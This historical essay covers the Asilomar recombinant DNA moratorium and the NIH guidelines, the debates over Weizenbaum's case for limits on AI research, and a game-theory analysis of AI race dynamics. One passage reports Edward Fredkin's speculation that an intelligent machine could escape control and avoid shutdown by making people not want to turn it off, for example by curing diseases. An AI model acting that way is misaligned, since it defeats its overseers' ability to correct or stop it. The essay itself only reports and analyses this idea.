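More than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar for four days in late February 1975, with lawyers, officials and journalists. They could not agree which experiments were dangerous, and Watson, who now regretted signing the letter, wanted to lift the moratorium with or without guidelines. On the last evening, a group of lawyers explained that scientists and their institutions might be liable if the research hurt anyone. Berg recalled that they "put the fear of God into the audience", and the organisers stayed up that night to write their recommendations.

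The organizers had meant to present the document as their own statement, without a vote, because they did not expect agreement. The participants insisted on voting and approved it overwhelmingly. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for an institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

The Asilomar recommendations replaced the moratorium with precautions graded by risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and that precautions should be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, using bacteria and vectors that could hardly survive outside the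 laboratory. Sydney Brenner, one of the conference's organisers, had already suggested graded risk categories to a British working party, according to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*, an article on gene regulation.

| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature |
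| Low | No pipetting by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that creates sprays | DNA from cold-blooded animals, in the safest host available |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure kept below that outside; hosts and vectors that multiply poorly elsewhere | DNA from mammals or birds, or from animal viruses |
| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of waste air and water; rigorously tested hosts | Giving the more virulent human pathogens new drug resistance |

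A biologist who wanted to clone a piece of monkey DNA, for instance, had to allow for the possibility that it contained a virus, so the work required a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host. Once the biologist had fully characterised the fragment, ordinary vectors were acceptable, and a low-risk laboratory might be enough when safer vectors became available.

Scientists were still to defer cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product. Type 2 experiments, which included work with tumour viruses, could now go ahead in principle, but most needed weakened hosts that biologists were still developing. The experiments that had caused the most fear were therefore delayed for longer than seven months.

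### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The NIH committee adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules and spent more than a year turning them into detailed guidelines. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing, to the dismay of the committee's chairman. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an NIH working paper, records some of the arguments. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned that a government could halt production of the pesticide DDT, but nobody could recall an escaped organism. He wanted researchers to use a microbe not associated with people or animals. Berg replied that scientists knew *E. coli* so well that it was the most likely to yield a really safe host. The lawyer Peter Barton Hutt thought physical containment depended too much on fallible people and wanted biological containment wherever there was any risk.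 The ethicist Daniel Callahan thought the "worriers" should get the benefit of the doubt, since researchers had a duty to do no harm but no duty to do this research. He still found the draft reasonable.

The draft had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3. To reach EK2, a laboratory had to show by testing that no more than one host cell in a hundred million could maintain the foreign DNA in conditions like those outside the laboratory. This replaced a judgement about whether a host seemed safe with a numerical limit that another laboratory could check.

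Fredrickson issued the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. NIH (1976) announced that they applied to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded. The guidelines did not have the force of law, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that an agency could enforce them on anyone who took its money.

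Fredrickson wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that in the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". He knew that opponents might sue if he issued the guidelines before finishing an environmental impact statement, but he thought further delay would be worse, so he issued them.

### Why the biologists complied

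Nobody enforced the moratorium, yet both Grace and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describe compliance as universal. Without enforcement, this can only mean that no violation became known. That is still striking, because many scientists had protested against the letter.

The moratorium's narrow scope helped it gain acceptance, and Grace reports that the committee limited the list partly for this reason. A laboratory that gave up both types of experiment could continue with the rest of molecular biology and a good deal of recombinant DNA work. The categories were also clear, so a researcher could usually tell whether a planned experiment was covered.

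The field was also small, which the astronomer Martin Rees suggests made a voluntary consensus easier to reach than it would be today. Newcomers often had to ask Berg, Cohen or Boyer for materials, so the people most worried about the hazards knew roughly who was planning what. Pressure from colleagues could work in such a field, as it had when Pollack complained to Berg.

The NIH's control of funding mattered more after the moratorium than during it. Scientists stopped for seven months because respected colleagues asked them to, but holding almost the whole field to detailed rules for years required making those rules a condition of funding. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines but apparently never did. Grace attributes this to social pressure and strong incentives, and notes that firms had more money than universities to spend on safety.

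The deadline may have been the most important condition, although nobody can test this. People who thought the fears were exaggerated had to wait only until February to argue their case, and a rival who cheated would have gained at most a few months. Fredrickson's remark about 1976 suggests that an open-ended voluntary ban might not have held.

The scientists also had selfish reasons to cooperate. Many wanted to show that they could regulate themselves before Congress did it for them. They did not yet face much commercial competition, although Stanford filed for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Yi points out that UCSF researchers later broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. He concludes that there is little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology during these races, which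 is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of a field that obeyed its own guidelines.

### How well founded the fear was

Recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe. Grace argues that this does not prove the moratorium was a mistake, because the scientists who wanted caution did not necessarily think a disaster was likely. Many called the danger speculative and very improbable, but even a small chance of a new epidemic could justify a few months' delay.

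It is harder to say whether they should have known better. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that new recombinant organisms would be at a disadvantage in nature and so posed no risk to the public. Biologists later learned that DNA often moves between species without human help. Fredrickson thought the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection, who knew that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Scientists still disagree on the question, and Grace tentatively sides with the majority at the time, who thought the concern was worth acting on.

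The scientists did not judge the risks impartially. Berg, Watson and the conference organiser Maxine Singer all noticed that researchers thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Even Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his fears if the work had been his own.

The absence of a disaster also does not show that the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The weakened strains of *E. coli* were hardier than their makers had believed. Grace gives an example in which organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures halve the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single outbreak would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Containment that usually works is of little use against a danger of that kind, so the scientists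 would have had to keep the ban. Grace finds it unclear whether they would have done so on a suspicion alone, given how much they wanted to continue.

Grace also found no sign that the participants tried to prevent dangers fifteen or more years away. David Baltimore, another of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on anything more than five years off, because what they could already do kept them busy. The moratorium is therefore weak evidence against John McCarthy's argument for waiting. The biologists acted without proof of harm, but the experiments were ready to begin.

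### Criticisms of the process

The law professor Alexander Capron made the most basic objection at Asilomar itself, telling the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio", which he called a social decision. The people choosing the rules also stood to gain most from continuing the research. The organisers had left out specialists in public health and the environment, and refused to publish a dissenting working group's view at length alongside the main recommendations. The historian Sheldon Krimsky suspects that the organisers feared an open split would invite outsiders to take control.

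Berg argues that nobody could fairly call the meeting secret, because many journalists attended. But the journalists had little say over the rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, provided a better test of whether outsiders could have helped. In 1976 the city council imposed its own three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. After more than a hundred hours of testimony, the board recommended rules close to the NIH guidelines, and the council made them law. The board's conclusion supports the scientists' rules but undermines the case for keeping residents out of the meeting.

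Critics also objected that the organisers limited Asilomar to accidents and deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Mertz's misgivings had been partly about the genetic engineering of people. On television in 1977 her former teacher at MIT, Ethan Signer, told Berg that the real issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". Berg and Baltimore answer that the conference succeeded because they confined it to scientific questions. They point to stem cell research, where a similar attempt failed because people disagreed about morals rather than hazards. Their answer explains well how the participants reached agreement in four days, but not who was supposed to settle the questions they left out.

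A third charge is that the scientists regulated themselves to avoid government regulation. Many of them said so, though at first the publicity made regulation more likely. Fredrickson counted twelve bills on DNA research in the Congress of 1977–78, while Distillations gives sixteen. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none became law. Berg thought the prospect of commercial products did more than anything else to end interest in a ban.

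The record only partly supports the defenders' best argument, that guidelines could adapt faster than a statute. The NIH guidelines needed changes within six months, but legal and administrative disputes largely prevented revisions for two and a half years. The new version that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments that by then seemed harmless and reduced the containment required for others. A law might well have gone unrevised for longer. But it would have covered private companies, which the NIH could not compel to comply, and elected representatives would have chosen the balance between risk and benefit.

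Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" in a television programme. Asked in the same programme whether he regretted the moratorium, Berg said only that it had been right "in that time and place".

### Michie's "holding operation"

The first person known to have applied the idea of the biologists' moratorium to AI was Donald Michie, who had spent the 1950s studying the genetics and embryology of mice. In a piece reprinted in his 1982 book *Machine Intelligence and Related Topics*, he described the fear that genetic research might accidentally produce a micro-organism that multiplied beyond people's ability to cope. He wrote that Britain's Medical Research Council had "recently" supported a six-month moratorium while experts studied the risk and drew up safeguards. He thought that machine intelligence research might conceivably raise "legitimate concerns of that character"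 one day. If it did, he would "certainly support such a 'holding operation'".

Michie almost certainly wrote it well before 1982. The book is an anthology of articles from "various, sometimes obscure, places", according to *Review of "Machine Intelligence and Related Topics"* (1983). Six months also passed between the Berg letter and January 1975, when a British working party under Lord Ashby reported on the same risks. The report recommended safety officers for laboratories, and The Spectator (1975) found "much sound sense" in it. Michie apparently knew that the experts had finished their work and still thought of the moratorium as recent, so 1975 or 1976 is the most likely date. The original may be "Life with intelligent machines", from a seminar volume of 1976, which appears in AIAI's *List of Publications* covering his whole career. Only the title and date suggest this, so it may have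 been something else.

If the date is right, Michie made the promise during the years when, according to Powell, he was trying and failing to reunite the Serbelloni group. The promise went further than anything the group had signed in 1972, because it conditionally committed him to support a moratorium, though he spoke only for himself.

Michie left the condition vague. His comparison suggests that it would be met if "competent" research authorities were worried about an accident or side effect of research that could spread faster than people could control it. A program that copied or improved itself without limit might qualify. Unemployment, or a government that used computers to watch its citizens, probably would not, although both had troubled his colleagues at Serbelloni. He did not ask for proof of harm, and the biologists had not had any. He also did not say who would decide whether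 a concern was legitimate, and his 1972 survey had shown how much his colleagues disagreed about the risk of a takeover.

In the mid-1970s AI was a small field funded mostly by a few public bodies, two of the conditions that had helped the biologists. But Berg could name the virus, the bacterium and the step he would leave out, whereas AI researchers had no comparable experiment to postpone.

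## Weizenbaum's case for limits on AI research and the replies to it, 1976–1979

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist whose article Michie had chosen as background for the Serbelloni meeting, named particular lines of computer research that he thought scientists should give up. AI researchers were soon arguing about the book over the early computer networks. Weizenbaum did not base his case on a fear that machines might take control. Edward Fredkin, a colleague at MIT, did have that fear, but he thought the research could not be stopped because someone else would continue it.

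### ELIZA and the argument of the book

Between 1964 and 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. Like therapists who follow Carl Rogers, it turned a patient's remarks back into questions. If a user typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA asked why she was unhappy. Weizenbaum considered this a gimmick. But The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recounts that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could use it in private. Some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone. These reactions disturbed Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany with his parents in 1936 and worked in a Pentagon-funded university department during the Vietnam War.

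Weizenbaum summed up his two main arguments in the book's preface, part of which the magazine Computers and People reprinted in 1976. He argued that people and machines differ, and that there are tasks nobody should give to computers, whether or not computers could do them. He held that, however intelligent machines became, there were "acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans".

Weizenbaum set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. John McCarthy, reviewing the book, took one of its main points to be that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* by quoting his own earlier statement that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He did think this intelligence would always differ from a person's, because a computer learns from its own experience of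 the world and cannot experience growing up as a human being. He concluded that its intelligence must remain "alien" with respect to a certain range of human affairs.

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, offered the counter-example of people who cannot see, hear or speak but develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This is good evidence that a mind can do without much of the usual input from the senses, but such people still have human bodies and grow up among other people. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had voted against the Asilomar recommendations the year before, was more sympathetic. The more persuasive part of Weizenbaum's case, he wrote in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, was that compassion and judgement may need the lifelong experience of having been human, or "in a word,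 of having shared love".

Weizenbaum was less clear about whether the limits were permanent. In a sentence that The New Republic quotes, he wrote that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, and that people therefore "ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" allows for a wise computer later, whereas the preface reserves some acts of thought for people however intelligent machines become. The two positions are consistent only if computers will never be wise about human affairs. These passages give some support to McCarthy's (1976) complaint, in a draft review dated 17 March, that Weizenbaum's view was hard to pin down because he made extreme statements and followed them with contradictory ones.

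### The work he wanted scientists to give up

Weizenbaum objected to some research as well as to some uses of computers. *A Computer and Its Man*, RAND's review of his book, describes both objections as part of the book's purpose. Weizenbaum gave two grounds for abandoning a project.

- **Obscenity.** Some projects should disgust every civilised person who so much as contemplates them. His example was a proposal to couple an animal's visual system and brain to computers. He put projects to replace human "respect, understanding, and love" with a computer system in the same category, including computer psychotherapy.
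- **Irreversible side effects.** Other projects would have effects that nobody could undo or entirely foresee. His example was automatic speech recognition. He was less absolute about such work, which he thought people should at least approach with great care, and should drop if it met no pressing human need that they could not readily meet in another way.

This was relinquishment, because he set no date or condition for resuming the work. He did not propose a law, a committee or a collective agreement among researchers to bring it about. He wrote that his judgements had "no moral force except on myself", and that scientists should learn to say "No!" when their own "inner voice" told them that an act was wrong. Wiener had likewise made a personal decision about missile research in 1947 and asked his colleagues to make theirs.

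The education writer Stephen Downes finds Weizenbaum's general plea for moral limits on science eloquent but thinks the two criteria are the weaker part of the argument. They were harder to apply than the biologists' list of 1974, because two conscientious computer scientists could disagree about whether a project was disgusting.

### Machine psychotherapy

McCarthy saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation on the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, but at a price to the patient and even to the surgeon. His reasoning went roughly like this:

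1. Treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them.
2. Professionals sometimes have to be detached. A surgeon could not cut into living flesh otherwise, but should keep hold somewhere of the patient as a whole person.
3. Nobody should ever lead patients to see *themselves* as mere objects.
4. Therapy by computer necessarily gives patients that image of themselves.
5. A computer therefore cannot cure them in a full sense of the word, and the image of humanity it spreads would cost human culture too much.

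Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Weizenbaum presented it as a fear and a belief, and in his reply he cited no evidence about patients. But it is partly a claim about what happens to people, which one could test by asking them.

Lederberg wanted to treat the whole matter in this way. He asked whether users were confused about what they were talking to, or whether many found the dialogue useful while knowing that they were "at best talking to themselves". He also asked whether anyone could show that such therapy worked and was worth its cost. He argued that patients in psychotherapy do most of the work themselves, and that a machine might help them much as a book does. He was sceptical about the idea but did not think this justified dismissing it. The story of Weizenbaum's secretary fits either view, because someone who knows that a program understands nothing may still want privacy,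 as she would when writing a diary.

Benjamin Kuipers, who worked at MIT's AI laboratory, took a third position. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, accepted that an "enormous cultural gulf" would separate people from an intelligent computer. Social scientists already knew a good deal about how much culture a psychiatrist or a judge must share with a client, and a computer would therefore be unsuitable for these jobs. Kuipers called this a technical judgement, whereas Weizenbaum had made a moral one, and the technical objection would no longer apply if someone closed the gulf.

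McCarthy wrote that he would not support using any existing program to treat patients, and he thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature until people understood mental processes better. He had used a similar argument for deferral in his 1973 memo, but against safeguards rather than an application. In practice, both he and Weizenbaum opposed building a computer therapist in 1976, but they disagreed about whether better science could ever make it acceptable.

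### Speech recognition

The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was funding research on speech-recognition programs. Lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, *And finally …*, list Weizenbaum's reasons for avoiding this research: the system might be too expensive even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and listening machines could monitor telephones.

McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of saying that the Defense Department supported speech recognition research in order to snoop on telephone calls. Weizenbaum denied having said this. He had written that the chief sponsor saw the project as a long step towards "a fully automated battlefield", and had added his own opinion that governments and other large organisations would use the results for snooping. He cited in support a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency intercepted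 virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States and sorted them by computer. He thought that only technical limits kept the agency from doing the same with telephone calls, and that speech recognition would remove those limits.

Weizenbaum meant his rule about side effects for cases in which a sponsor funds a technology for one purpose and others use it for another.

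Lederberg agreed that the concern was real. He thought speech recognition might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible and destroy the telephone's value for private conversation, but might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words. He concluded that both possibilities would heavily burden social institutions and that people should know about them in advance. But he did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations were dangerous, since people could still argue the case against Prometheus, Gutenberg, Galileo and Faraday.

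The St Andrews slides end with "Sorry Joe, AI is out there…". Speech recognition is now an ordinary feature of telephones, so Weizenbaum was wrong about the cost. Cheap speech recognition helps people who cannot type or hear, which weakens his claim that it would meet no pressing need. But it also strengthens his argument, because it makes monitoring a great many conversations cheaper, which was the harm he had in mind.

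### The quarrel over politics and tone

Much of the exchange had little to do with whether anyone should give up research. McCarthy wrote that the book's rhetoric and political assumptions owed much to the "new left", and warned outside readers that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum compared the "new left" remark to the earlier use of "pinko" and "commie", and called the one about appointments "bizarre and absurd".

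Two days later McCarthy conceded that he would have to drop the "new left" sentence unless he could put it more clearly, and that he should reformulate the remark about academic politics. He would not drop the political point altogether, because he had made it "specifically to defend the Defense Department". Weizenbaum had put "Defense" in quotation marks, and McCarthy thought the estrangement of scientists from the military had hurt the country. If Weizenbaum would leave out his attacks on the department, McCarthy would "cheerfully omit defending it". McCarthy then challenged Weizenbaum to a debate at MIT that would exclude politics, the origins of each man's views and university appointments. He evidently thought that his main objections did not depend on these topics.

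Other reviewers disliked the way Weizenbaum treated his colleagues. Kuipers thought that Weizenbaum's "harsh and sometimes shrill" accusations obscured important concerns, and tried to restate those concerns more calmly. Lederberg complained that Weizenbaum had bludgeoned other researchers with quotations from twenty years before.

Lederberg also had trouble with his own tone. In the version of his review that he sent to McCarthy in March, Lederberg (1976) wrote that people who "deify the machines deserve the human sacrifices" that might follow. In the revised version, he warned instead that giving up human responsibility for moral decisions could "once again ignite the holocaust". This is probably the change that Lederberg (1976) mentioned to a colleague in September, when he said he had altered one sentence after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended interpretation. In April, Weizenbaum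 (1976) had written to Lederberg that he was "stunned" by Lederberg's response and that they could not settle the matter over the network.

By September Stanford was preparing to print the reviews together. Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that McCarthy seemed disinclined to modify his review, or, in Weizenbaum's word, to correct it. Weizenbaum found the review by the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan inoffensive and deep enough to deserve a carefully written answer, but did not expect to have time for one. Buchanan's review, the most careful of them, did not get the full reply that the angriest one did. The collection appeared in November, according to the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical reports*.

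The quarrels continued in 1977, when colleagues accused Weizenbaum of being a "carbon-based chauvinist", prejudiced against artificial beings that did not yet exist. He told *The New York Times*, "I have pronounced heresy and I am a heretic."

### Objections to the argument itself

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, tries to reduce the book to a short argument before criticising it. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever people cannot describe in a language. It would follow that nobody should command computers to deal with human affairs.

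He thought the idea of a whole person was too vague to support this inference. People sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous, such as when they vote. The inference is also weak because a human official who decides a case from a form ignores most of the applicant's life too. Weizenbaum would presumably have objected to some of those officials, but then the fault is not unique to computers.

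Buchanan next objected that the rule about side effects would forbid too much, because research on energy, communication, transport and "almost anything interesting enough" to matter in the next century would have effects that nobody could foresee. He somewhat overstated the problem, since Weizenbaum's rule applies only when the effects are also irreversible, and it takes account of human need. Even so, it is hard to think of an important technology that clearly passes the rule. Buchanan added that researchers find out what computers cannot do by working at the boundary between human and machine abilities, so the rule might prevent people from learning where that boundary lies.

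Buchanan was most troubled by Weizenbaum's attitude to giving reasons. Discussing recombinant DNA research, which he also attacked in a letter to *Science* in July 1976, Weizenbaum had asked whether the duty "to exempt life itself from the madness of treating everything as an object" was not reason enough for stopping. "Why does it have to be explained?" he wrote. Buchanan answered that the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions if scientists do not explain why they halt or continue their work. He added that knowing a scientist has consulted his conscience makes nobody safer, since others don't know what he concluded.

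This argument is convincing for any stop that needs other people's cooperation. Berg's committee had named the experiments and explained the hazard, and its critics could dispute both. A scientist who only declines to do certain work owes the public much less explanation. Weizenbaum mostly asked for individual refusals, but he also described some projects as wrong for anyone to pursue, and that claim needs reasons that others can examine.

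McCarthy pressed Weizenbaum on the same weakness. He asked him to define obscenity in research and to say how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of it. He also asked how the remark about treating life as an object applied to recombinant DNA, since the biologists had apparently worried only that something infectious might escape. Weizenbaum's objection went beyond the concern behind the biologists' moratorium, because he thought some research was wrong even if nothing escaped.

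McCarthy also feared outside control of science. He wrote that people who wanted to assess technologies in advance were seeking a power of approval over science, and that Weizenbaum was helping them. He argued that once someone calls research obscene, others start to ask how to prevent it, and he wondered what might come of Senator Edward Kennedy reading Weizenbaum's book. The worry had some basis, since Kennedy soon proposed a national commission to license recombinant DNA laboratories, but Weizenbaum had not asked for such licensing. He wrote that people should discuss dangerous views rather than suppress them, and that they did not need "expert" guidance on moral questions.

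Several critics agreed that computers posed some danger and proposed limits on how people used them. Kuipers thought it must be "emphatically clear" that a human being is responsible for anything a machine does, at least until someone works out what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. Buchanan wanted managers to understand the basis of a program's decisions and to remain willing to override them. He also wanted programs that could show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. Researchers could pursue this useful aim without stopping their work. But it depends on the user having time to follow the explanation, and Wiener had pointed out in 1960 that a machine may finish its task first.

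Michie debated Weizenbaum on the British television programme *Voices* in 1984. Tebbutt (1984), in *Good Data Going Bad*, wrote that Michie was broadly there to defend AI and Weizenbaum to attack it, and that neither used his time well. Michie had been willing to support a "holding operation" for research that might spread out of control, but a computer therapist poses no such danger.

### Fredkin's fears

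Fredkin had a different reason for concern. In 1973 he directed Project MAC (Fredkin, 1973, *Project MAC Progress Report X*), the large MIT computing project that Robert Fano was running in 1964 when Fano said that nobody could stop such things. The writer Pamela McCorduck interviewed Fredkin for her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979).

Fredkin told her that machines with independent goals would come eventually. He thought there might be a way to postpone or perhaps even avoid them, but he did not know of one. Like Wiener, he doubted that people could keep a far more intelligent machine as a slave. He also thought its speed would cut people off from it. In his example, two machines, Sam and George, are talking, and someone asks Sam what they are talking about. Sam can only answer "Things in general", because before the question is finished, Sam has said more to George than all the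 people who ever lived have said in their lives.

He expected that once machines started to become intelligent, they would advance as far in hours as human societies had in tens of thousands of years. If this happened at Stanford, he said, the Stanford AI laboratory might suddenly have immense power. He thought people could not rely on turning the machine off, because it could make sure that nobody wanted to, for example by providing cures for a few diseases.

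Fredkin said that he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry in this way. Some colleagues agreed with him but thought it would be a great disservice to mention it. Others told him to wait until it was more obvious that intelligent machines were coming. "I think by then it'll be too late," he said. If he was right about the speed, this is a serious reply to the deferral argument, because the signs people were waiting for might appear only hours before they needed to act. But he gave no evidence for the speed, and neither had Good when he argued for an intelligence explosion. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, shared some of Fredkin's concern. He told McCorduck that a certain number of people should be thinking about whether AI would one day be a huge disaster.

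Weizenbaum very likely quoted Fredkin in his book without naming him, though the identification depends on McCarthy's memory of a conversation with Fredkin. McCarthy had objected to an anonymous source in one of the book's notes, and Weizenbaum explained that the source had let him quote an internal memorandum on condition that he withhold the name. McCarthy then wrote to Fredkin about "your memo". He recalled Fredkin telling him that Weizenbaum had simply announced that he would quote him without attribution, and asked which account was right. McCarthy's file does not include an answer.

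### Why Fredkin thought nobody could stop

Despite his fears, Fredkin told McCorduck that the one thing people could not do was decide not to work on AI, "because someone, somewhere, will". He said the Russians were already working on it. He also expected hardware to become so cheap that a newspaper boy could buy it with a month's savings, after which a lone genius might build an intelligent machine in private. He thought governments could not license computers, and that only an immediate worldwide death penalty for using electricity might work. He therefore considered what Weizenbaum wanted impossible.

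He thought the only reasonable course was to develop AI in the way that was best for society. He argued that a mad scientist in the mountains of Ecuador might be building a dangerous machine, and that only another artificial intelligence could find the scientist. McCarthy hoped to ask an intelligent machine what people should do, and Fredkin pointed out that this assumed the good guys would have such a machine first.

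This race argument is much fuller than Wiener's of 1948 or Fano's remark about the river, but it answers only part of Weizenbaum's case. A scientist who refuses to build a computer therapist because it is wrong has not made a mistake if someone else builds one. The argument does count against Weizenbaum where he wanted to prevent a consequence, such as the monitoring of telephone calls, since a few refusals would not prevent it.

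Fredkin expected cheaper computers to end the need for large laboratories and government money, which he called a "temporary phase". This implies that in 1979 a few funders could still have slowed the work. Computers did become as cheap as he expected, but the builders of the most capable AI systems responded by using far more of them, so the phase has lasted much longer than he thought.

### The race argument as a game

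A simple game shows what the race argument depends on. Two laboratories, A and B, must each decide whether to stop or continue without knowing what the other will do. Each pair of numbers gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| Choices | Going alone wins a prize | The danger is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A continues, B stops | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
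| A stops, B continues | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both continue | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that a laboratory wins a prize by continuing alone. If laboratory B stops, laboratory A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and so does B. Both end up with 1, although both would have got 3 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop does not help, because each laboratory gains by breaking it.

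If the danger is shared, a laboratory that continues alone may lose control of its machine and suffer along with everyone else, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2. If B stops, A now gets 3 by stopping and only 2 by continuing. Mutual restraint becomes stable, because neither laboratory has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But if B continues, A still gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping, so a race is stable too.

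Which of the two happens depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will stop.

- By stopping, A can expect 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*.
- By continuing, A can expect 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

Stopping is better for A when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one half, so A must think B is more likely than not to stop. In the game with a prize, continuing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. This is always 1 more than stopping, so continuing is better for A however likely B is to stop.

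Fredkin's scientist in Ecuador makes trust harder to achieve. Suppose A has several rivals, any one of whom can spoil the agreement by continuing, and A is 90 per cent sure, independently, that each will stop. With six rivals, the chance that all will stop is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, so A should stop, but with seven it falls to about 48 per cent, and A should continue. An agreement can thus fail even when every member is probably sincere, so the members' ability to check on one another matters a great deal.

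The laboratories also have to agree about the danger. If B believes that going alone is worth 4, B will continue whatever A does. If A knows this, it will continue too, even if it thinks that going alone is worth only 2. Michie's 1972 survey had found no such agreement among researchers.

Finally, the race argument depends on a laboratory getting more by joining a race (1) than by staying out (0). Fredkin justified this difference by saying that society would need intelligent machines of its own for protection. But he also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine under control. If a race ends in the same disaster for everyone, whoever wins, joining is also worth 0. A laboratory that stops then loses nothing if its rival continues and gains if its rival stops, so it no longer needs to trust its rival to stop.

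## From refusing military work to the AAAI panel, 1983–2009

Joseph Weizenbaum had asked scientists to consult their consciences individually. In the 1980s, American computer scientists organised against particular military projects, and some publicly pledged to take no money for one of them. AI's main scientific society first examined the field's long-term dangers in 2008, when its president appointed a panel of researchers to do so.

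### Objections to the Strategic Computing programme

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to develop AI and the computers to run it. Its first three applications were a self-driving vehicle, a "pilot's associate" and a system for managing the ships around an aircraft carrier in battle. The initiative cost about $1 billion over ten years, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of the group that led the opposition to it.

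That group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), grew out of a mailing list about nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In 1984 three of its leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, criticised Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and so opposed using them for decisions in which a mistake could be devastating. They were objecting to a use of AI, and meeting their objection would not have required any laboratory to stop work.

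Good and Fredkin had worried that machines would become too capable, whereas CPSR worried that generals would trust machines that were not capable enough. Its members debated whether to argue that such weapons were wrong or that they would not work, and Smith strongly favoured the technical argument. People who disagreed about politics could agree that large programs contain errors, but an objection based on unreliability gets weaker as the machines improve.

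Scientists did refuse to work on a different programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for an automatic defence against Soviet missiles. In late 1985 eight members of Berkeley's computer science division, including the prominent theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, signed a pledge not to apply for or accept the programme's money. *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* reproduces the pledge, which called the plan "technically dubious and politically unwise". By October 1986 nearly 7,000 academics and graduate students nationwide had signed a similar pledge, including nearly 60 per cent of the staff of twenty leading physics departments. Signers gave up fairly little, because the pledge ruled out money from only one office and they could still accept other military research funding.

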